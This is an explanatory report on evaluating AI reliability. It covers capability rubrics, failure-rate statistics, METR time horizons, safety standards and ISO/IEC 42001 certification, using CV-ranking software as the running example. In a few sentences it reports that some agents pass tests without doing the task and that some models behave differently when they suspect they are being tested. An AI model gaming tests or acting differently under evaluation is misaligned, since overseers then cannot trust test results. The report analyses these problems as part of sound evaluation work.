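Difficulty predicts failure better when researchers break it down by kind. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science, each on a scale from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The team ran 15 models on the questions and trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether a model would succeed.

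One of the models had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. An ability of 4 means that a model solves about half the tasks at level 4. The model solved 90.5% of the questions in a school mathematics benchmark, which typically requires level 2 or lower on these scales, but only 13.3% in an olympiad benchmark, which requires levels around 4 and 5. The average of the two scores would have been a poor estimate of either.

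The assessor's accuracy depended on how unfamiliar the questions were:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the assessor's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting a model's average accuracy for every question would give an AUROC of 0.5, as with System C. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 is much better, but it still ranks a random success and a random failure the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) shows that the loss on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. It suggests that this was because the benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and contained too few questions hard enough to make the best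 models fail. Both problems matter more as models improve.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to coding agents with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and calculates the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). An agent with ability 2 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The team estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference solutions. On all four benchmarks, their predictions were better than a forecast from each agent's average success rate. Someone with a new problem, unlike a benchmark designer, has no reference solution to use.

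An AUROC in this field can also measure how well a predictor fits known results instead of how well it predicts new ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.937, but for agent-task pairs whose results the researchers had already observed.

Two more papers build on the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed, so a level keeps its meaning as models improve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Forecasts need both capabilities and propensities because some models behave differently when someone is testing them.

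For the ranking software, a provider could replace the general rubrics with features of a CV, such as its layout, language, length and number of career changes. Training such an assessor takes little computation. Once they had the ratings and test results, Zhou and colleagues needed four seconds per model on an ordinary processor. Most of the effort would go into having recruiters judge which CVs the software had misread.

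### How well people foresee failures

Recruiters will mostly form their own expectations from the results they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collecting 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who had seen what a model got right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. People generalised in predictable ways, but the models' successes did not always follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

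For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. People distrust a weak model and give it only 100 easy cases. It gets 95 right and 5 wrong, for a total of 95 − 45 = 50 points. They trust a stronger model more and give it 300 cases, including harder ones. It gets 264 right and 36 wrong, for a total of 264 − 324 = −60 points.

The experiment used general benchmark questions, whereas a recruiter who works with one product for months might learn its weaknesses. But learning them requires feedback, which employers seldom get about rejected applicants. The provider is better placed to find these weaknesses and should list them in the instructions, with examples of CVs that the software misjudges.

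### What the ranking software should do when unsure

When a prediction about an applicant is uncertain, the software should pass the file to a recruiter and leave the applicant out of the automatic ranking. If it gave the applicant a low score instead, the applicant would be rejected because the prediction was uncertain. Before scoring, an assessor can hold back CVs that the model will probably misread, similar to the reject rules that Zhou and colleagues suggest for cases where an error would have serious consequences. After scoring, the software can also hold back applicants whose conformal set contains both labels.

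The threshold should depend on how the time spent reading a file compares with the harm of missing a qualified applicant. Suppose reading a file takes 5 minutes, and the employer considers missing a qualified applicant as bad as 100 minutes of wasted reading. A recruiter should then read every file with more than a 5% chance of belonging to a qualified applicant. This works only if the software is well calibrated at low probabilities. A good overall ECE doesn't establish that, so the provider has to check that about 50 of every 1,000 applicants with a stated chance of 5% are qualified.

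If the rule sends 120 files to the recruiter, reading them takes ten hours. An employer without that much time can raise the threshold, but should first see an estimate of how many more qualified applicants it would then miss. The recruiter should read the files without their scores, since a low score may influence their judgement of cases the software could not decide.

The software may refer some groups of applicants more often than others. If applicants with career breaks make up 10% of the pool but 40% of the referrals, any delay or haste in reading referrals affects them disproportionately. The provider should therefore report coverage and error rates together, both overall and by group. A provider that reports only the error rate can improve it by having the software abstain more often.

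## Estimating failure rates from tests

Some failures should almost never happen, so a provider may not see one in testing. Suppose the ranking software occasionally leaves an application out of the ranked list, so the recruiter never sees it. The provider tests the software with 3,000 applications and finds all of them in the list. Software that leaves out one application in 5,000 would still pass this test 55% of the time.

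### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the software loses fewer than 1 application in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to show that.

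Even one failure weakens the claim considerably:

| Failures seen | Upper bound (95%) | Bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 632 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 476 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 387 | 7,750 |

A provider should set the rule for extending a test before testing begins. If it plans 3,000 trials and adds another 1,740 only when it sees one failure, software with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that percentage. If the provider repairs the fault instead of extending the test, it has a new version, and the count starts again.

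### Target rates in older safety engineering

Engineers who build chemical plants, railway signals and aircraft have worked with explicit failure rates for decades. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets one scale of failure rates for systems that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that work continuously. The table shows the highest failure rate each level allows and how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require to support it.

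| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Aviation has a stricter target. US and European regulators accept a failure that could destroy a large aircraft only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or lower.

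Neither field expects developers to confirm such rates for software by testing. IEC 61508 applies its numbers mainly to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design mistakes, so the standard prescribes development and checking methods that get stricter at higher levels. A "SIL 3" label on software therefore largely indicates how its developers worked. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, takes a similar approach.

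### The case against relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers settled for this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that the necessary tests would take far too long. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

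Developers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates. As with the two text-extraction programs, multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli replied that testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than independence would predict.

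Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion about a system sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run another t hours without failure is only about even. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have about an even chance of a billion more.

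### Adding other evidence

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so the replies concern what evidence an assessor may use besides test results. Assessors usually have some, such as the record of the team's earlier products or a proof that part of the program is correct. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, lets them use such knowledge cautiously. The assessor states one prior belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

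Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the software loses at most 1 application in 10,000. The method assumes that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with a probability of 90%, and just over 1 in 1,000 with a probability of 10%. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

An assessor who starts at 90% confidence reaches 95% after 830 clean trials, instead of the 3,000 required by the rule of three. One who starts at 50% needs about 3,270. Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing only if it is strong. If the 90% is based on the provider's good procedures, someone has to know how often procedures like these produce software with such a low failure rate.

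Redundancy can also be more convincing than Butler and Finelli's objection suggests if one of the two components is very simple. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that the chance of both failing is at most the failure rate of the complex component multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. This holds because a component without faults never fails, even in hard cases. For lost applications, the simple component could be a counter that compares the number of files received with the number in the output. If the software loses 1 file in 1,000 and the counter has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the probability that a file is lost unnoticed is at most 1 in 100,000.

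Staged release limits how many people are exposed to failures while evidence accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the next 3,000 have a 50% chance of being failure-free, but the next 300 have a 91% chance. The provider could start with one employer and 300 applicants, then expand. This makes users part of the test, so it is defensible only where someone will notice a failure and can correct it, as when a recruiter can still rank a lost application a day late.

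### What self-driving fleets have shown

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the argument about testing to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving in the US. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

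Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It gives no separate result for fatal crashes because it considers the distance too short for statistical significance. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers, about three deaths would have occurred over that distance. A single death would raise the distance a fleet needs from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

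Crashes with serious injuries are more common, so Waymo can compare its rate with that of human drivers sooner. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Even the upper bound for three events, 7.75 over 271.3 million miles, is about a seventh of the human rate. The improvement varies with the type of crash. The fleet had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for human drivers over the same distance, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169.

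The company did the analysis itself, but others can repeat it because it uses crash reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The comparison adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive, but not for the time of day. It covers cities with little snow and excludes motorways. It also pools many software releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. It is therefore strong evidence about the fleet's overall record on these streets, but weaker evidence about the current release.

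A large fleet can therefore provide the statistical evidence on injuries that seemed out of reach in 2016, but only after the cars are on the road. Waymo bases its release decisions on other evidence, assembled in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. In one study, the company simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

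### Errors over long tasks

Miles are fairly uniform units, but the tasks people give to AI agents range from seconds to weeks. An agent can fail at any step of a task. If each step succeeds with probability s, errors are independent and the agent cannot repair them, a task of n steps succeeds with probability s^n. At 99% per step, a task of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time and a task of 100 steps only 37%. To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, the agent needs 99.99% reliability on each. Real agents often notice and correct mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but one wrong assumption at the start can also spoil every later step.

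METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls with task length. For each of its software tasks, it estimates how long a human expert needs, usually by timing people. It then runs an agent six times per task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to that human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

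These two values allow a rough check of the compounding formula:

| Success rate | GPT-5 on METR's type of curve | If errors occurred at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 was less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant error rate would imply. A likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

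METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Nguyen and Fithian give another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes has little to do with how hard it is for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a slight change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

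Newer models have far longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks are unreliable. In November it published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

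Faisal does not state the success rate used for the working-week horizon, but METR's headline figure is usually the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon were still about a fifth as long, it would be around one working day. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so the trend is probably more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

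### Dependent trials and changing systems

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and with AI this is seldom true. Suppose the provider's 3,000 test applications use only 300 layouts, with ten applications each. If the layout alone determines whether the software loses a file, the provider has in effect run 300 trials, which support a rate below 1 in 100. In less extreme cases, with m applications per layout and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of trials is

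n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, the 3,000 applications are equivalent to 545 independent trials and support a failure rate below 1 in 182. METR's standard analysis assumes that results are independent, which Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong", although the estimated curves may still be right. Their model accounts for related tasks and repeated attempts at the same task.

A failure rate also applies only to the version tested. A provider that releases an update every month would need 36,000 failure-free trials a year to support the same claim for each version. In conventional software, engineers can often show that an update does not affect a certain function and reuse the earlier evidence for it. This is much harder to show for a retrained model, because retraining can change every parameter at once. If the provider rents its language model, the supplier may also change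 the model while the rest of the product stays the same.

A test record with no observed failures is also weaker evidence if the tester misses some failures. If a check catches 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with none detected support a failure rate below 1 in 800. Some agents make this problem worse by finding ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cases before it calculates a time horizon.

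### When tests differ from use

More trials cannot correct for a test that differs from the system's real work. When it enlarged its set of tasks, METR (2026) stressed the importance of defining the task distribution on which it measures performance. Its original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas work in a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten standards.

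OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for research work inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, coding agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 46% of cases in October 2026, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

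*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from a general capability index into horizons, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But other evidence also suggests that models do worse on real work than benchmarks imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

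A model may also behave differently in tests than in use because it suspects a test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Suspicion does not prove that a model behaves differently, but if it does, a clean record describes its behaviour under test, and more trials of the same kind only measure that behaviour more precisely. Suppose a model suspects a test in 2,700 of 3,000 clean trials. Only the other 300 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 100. This is a greater concern for agents tested in staged surroundings than for the ranking software, which can receive the same kinds of files in tests as in use.

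### Functional safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly. Its standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to a design and each design to code, which is impossible for the parameters of a trained network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI, except to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Three newer documents are intended to provide the missing guidance.

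**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, published in January 2024, classifies AI by how directly it affects safety, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that is separate and cannot influence it. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. No such methods are known for Class III. Large neural networks would probably reach Class II at best. One method the report describes is to have a simpler, conventional component supervise the AI and take over if necessary. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

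**ISO/IEC TS 22440** is to turn this material into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component and its training data, gather evidence that it meets them, and keep monitoring it after release. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO must convert to another type of document or withdraw within six years.

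These documents combine evidence about development, tests, and limits on what the AI component can do by itself. They do not offer a way to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. The ranking software is outside their main scope because functional safety concerns physical harm, not unfair rejection. Its provider can still adopt the idea of a simple supervisor. A counter that compares the number of files received with the number ranked is easy to verify and works the same way after every retraining.

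## ISO/IEC 42001: the AI management system and its certificate

A counter that detects lost applications helps only if someone reads it and has the authority to stop a release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how to organise such work. It sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. Certifiers can confirm that an organisation has such a system, but the standard does not set an accuracy, error rate or other performance level for a model.

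Organisations of any size can apply the standard, so both the provider of the ranking software and an employer that uses it could obtain a certificate. CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, according to *Information technology*, a catalogue page from the distributor iTeh Standards. However, a certificate does not establish compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. EN 18286 is the standard intended for that purpose.

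### What the organisation has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, whose structure appears in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025), a preview of the standard:

- **Clause 4, context.** The organisation establishes what its AI systems are for, what its own role is and whose expectations it has to meet. It then sets the scope of the management system. If the scope covers only one department, "organisation" in the other clauses means that department.
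- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management issues an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. It also decides who is responsible for the AIMS and who reports on how well it works.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses measures against them. Designated managers must approve the risks that remain. A separate impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation also sets objectives for its AI.
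- **Clause 7, support.** It provides staff, skills and other resources, and keeps its documents under control.
- **Clause 8, operation.** It carries out its plans, including the risk and impact assessments.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** It monitors and measures results and audits itself, and top management reviews the findings.
- **Clause 10, improvement.** When it finds a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement, it corrects the failure and removes the cause.

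The provider of the ranking software might set the objective that 90% of qualified applicants reach the top group. A competitor could set 70% and hold the same certificate, because under the standard "AI objectives are set by the organization". The standard defines performance to include the results of AI systems as well as those of the management system, so the provider cannot measure only its management processes, but it decides which results to measure.

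Annex C of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists robustness, alongside safety and security, among the objectives an organisation might adopt. The annex is informative, which in a standard means that it contains no requirements. A provider may therefore choose other objectives, but it would need to explain how it deals with any robustness risks it has identified.

### Choosing controls and justifying omissions

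A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex. The subjects in the left-hand column below come from RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, and the examples show what the provider of the ranking software might do.

| Subject | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| AI policies | A rule against selling the software for jobs on which nobody has validated it |
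| Responsibilities | A named manager who can block a release |
| Resources | An inventory of the data, tools and computers behind the product |
| Impact assessment | A study of what applicants lose through a wrong score |
| System development | Tests on scanned and two-column CVs before each release |
| Data | Records of where the training CVs came from and who labelled them |
| Transparency | Instructions that describe the CVs the software misjudges |
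| Responsible use | A check that employers use the software only for its intended purpose |
| Third parties | A contract that obliges the supplier of the language model to announce changes |

The organisation first determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks them against Annex A for omissions. It may add controls of its own. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control if neither its risk assessment nor an external requirement makes that control necessary. For instance, an employer that buys finished software has little need for a control on how developers document a model's design.

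The provider could hardly justify leaving out testing, but it can still overlook a particular test. If its risk assessment leaves out page layout, the statement of applicability may be formally complete even though nobody tests two-column CVs. A note in the standard also warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". To find out whether a control works as intended, the provider has to measure the software's behaviour with and without it.

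### How it compares with ISO 9001

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and much of its wording with other management standards, including ISO 9001. A firm that already works to ISO 9001 can therefore extend its internal audits and document control to AI.

According to ANSI, ISO 9001 concentrates on customer and regulatory requirements. The customers of the ranking software are employers, who may be satisfied with a product that treats applicants badly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the provider to consider the applicants too.

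ISO 9001 addresses products more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its main clauses require a firm to check products against acceptance criteria before release and to deal with those that fail. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the testing of AI systems mainly through Annex A, which an organisation may depart from if it can justify doing so. A provider that follows both standards would have stronger release procedures than one that follows only ISO/IEC 42001, but either provider would still choose many of the criteria itself.

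The new edition of ISO 9001 appeared on 16 September 2026, and certified firms have until 30 September 2029 to adopt it, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's *ISO 9001:2026 Revision*. DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* describes more emphasis on quality culture and ethical behaviour, and separate clauses for risks and opportunities. Even with these changes, ISO 9001 is not an AI standard.

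### One certification from start to finish

**Accreditation.** Before applying, the provider should check that an accreditation body has assessed the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically. Since July 2025, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) has added rules for AI to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditation board, NABCB, combines both sets in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists which of its documents addresses each rule, and the board's assessors review the entries.

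Accredited certification took time to become widely available. Almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that BSI, a British certifier, was the first to receive accreditation for the standard from the UK's accreditation service. BSI (2026) announced the equivalent American accreditation in March 2026.

To apply for certification, the provider proposes a scope and gives details of its sites, outsourced work and any consultants who helped it prepare. It must also tell the certifier about any material the auditors will not be allowed to see, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

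In **stage 1**, auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the provider is ready for stage 2. They read the policy, the risk assessment and the other required documents. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes interviews and a review with top management. The auditors report any weakness that could later count as a nonconformity, and the provider gets time to address it. Serious gaps can delay or cancel stage 2.

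In **stage 2**, the auditors check whether the provider follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. NABCB's checklist requires them to tell the provider at the closing meeting that their evidence comes from a sample, which leaves some uncertainty.

This uncertainty can be large. Suppose the provider released 24 updates in a year and skipped the layout test for three of them. An auditor who examines the records of five randomly chosen updates has a 48% chance of missing all three. The rules do not require auditors to run the software themselves.

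**Nonconformities.** A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. A missing test record for one update would probably be minor. It would probably be major if staff had never run the tests that the procedure requires. Auditors must cite the requirement and the evidence, but may not suggest a cause or solution, because the certifier would then be advising the firm it audits.

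The provider needs only an acceptable plan for fixing a minor nonconformity before it can receive the certificate. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must first verify the repair. If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

A less obvious case is a system that misses its target, such as ranking software that finds 84% of qualified applicants when the objective is 90%. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives of its AIMS, so they should not ignore the shortfall. But if the provider had already recorded it, found the cause and started work on a repair, the auditors could reasonably conclude that the management system was working, even though the shortfall still affected applicants.

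Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate identifies its scope and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so the provider may not put the certifier's mark on its software.

**Surveillance and renewal.** Auditors return at least once every calendar year, starting within 12 months of the certification decision. They review internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, but need not re-examine the whole system. In the third year, a recertification audit covers all the requirements. The certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and can suspend the certificate if the provider seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

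Between visits, the provider must report changes that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The rules' examples include a new owner, new key staff and a change of scope, but not a retrained model. An update released a month after an audit could therefore be in use for most of a year before an auditor sees its test records, and an auditor might never see them.

### Auditor competence and audit time

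Auditors who know management systems but not machine learning might accept a test report without noticing that the test data were unsuitable. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) justifies ISO/IEC 42006 on the general ground that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles matters such as data quality and risk.

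Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent audit experience. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's industry, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

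One year of AI-related work seems enough to check whether a provider followed its test plan, but it is little preparation for judging whether a 90% threshold is suitable for hiring or whether the test CVs resemble those that applicants send. The certifier can bring in technical experts, who would be more help in assessing the test CVs than the threshold.

The standard also sets a minimum basis for calculating audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a certifier, gives these figures in auditor days, where one day means one auditor working for one day:

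| People involved with AI | Developer or provider | Producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

A "producer" here is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products. A provider with 40 people and several roles would get 11.5 auditor days, which a team of three could complete in four days. In that time, the auditors have to cover policies, staff, data, suppliers and risks as well as tests.

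Headcount is a sensible measure of how many people auditors have to interview, but it is a poor guide to risk, as it is under Article 17. The audit estimate for an eight-person firm would start from at most 6.5 days, however many applicants its software scores. Sensiba notes that organisational complexity also counts, so the final figure may differ.

### Certified companies and the scope of their certificates

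Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, announced its certificate in November 2024. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced one in January 2025, issued by Schellman, a certifier accredited by the US accreditation board, ANAB. Microsoft also announced one in 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its AI assistants for office work.

The AWS certificate shows why the scope matters. As announced, it covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for companies; Transcribe, which turns speech into text; and Textract, which extracts text from documents. Suppose the provider of the ranking software used Textract at the time to read scanned CVs. An employer could conclude that AWS ran Textract under a management system that outside auditors had examined, but not that Textract read two-column CVs correctly.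 The certificate also gave no assurance about other AWS services or about the provider's ranking model, which AWS had not built.

Buyers cannot always find the scope so easily. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives the company, the standard and a date, but no scope. A buyer who wants to know exactly which activities the auditors covered should read the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its trust portal. Certifiers must also normally confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

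Some companies describe their certificates more carefully than others. Anthropic called its certificate independent validation that it had implemented a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is close to what an auditor checks. The software company Anaplan wrote that an audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability, but auditors check only a sample, which can support such a claim without proving it.

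### The case for and against the standard

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it makes someone answerable for an AI system's risks. If the system gives low scores to applicants with career breaks, the provider's records should show who assessed that risk, which measures they chose and which manager accepted the remaining risk. Without such records, investigators would have to reconstruct the decision from memory and old emails. The catalogue text from iTeh Standards also presents accountability and traceable decisions as benefits.

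The standard also gives buyers and sellers a common vocabulary. Instead of writing its own questionnaire, an employer can ask five software vendors for their statements of applicability and compare which controls each one left out. NIST has matched parts of its AI Risk Management Framework to clauses and controls in the final draft of the standard, so firms that already use the framework can reuse some of their work.

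Critics can object that the public sees very little of what an audit finds. Under NABCB's checklist, certifiers must keep almost everything they learn about a client confidential. A provider with a dozen minor nonconformities in its testing may hold the same certificate as one whose auditors found nothing wrong. Confidentiality makes it easier for firms to show auditors their code and data, and a provider can still share its audit report. An employer can make sharing the report a condition of purchase.

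Another objection is that the provider chooses and pays its auditor. Certifiers may not advise clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, and they must separate the audit from the certification decision. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a certifier known to be strict may still lose clients to a more lenient one. Researchers have measured such effects in other industries.

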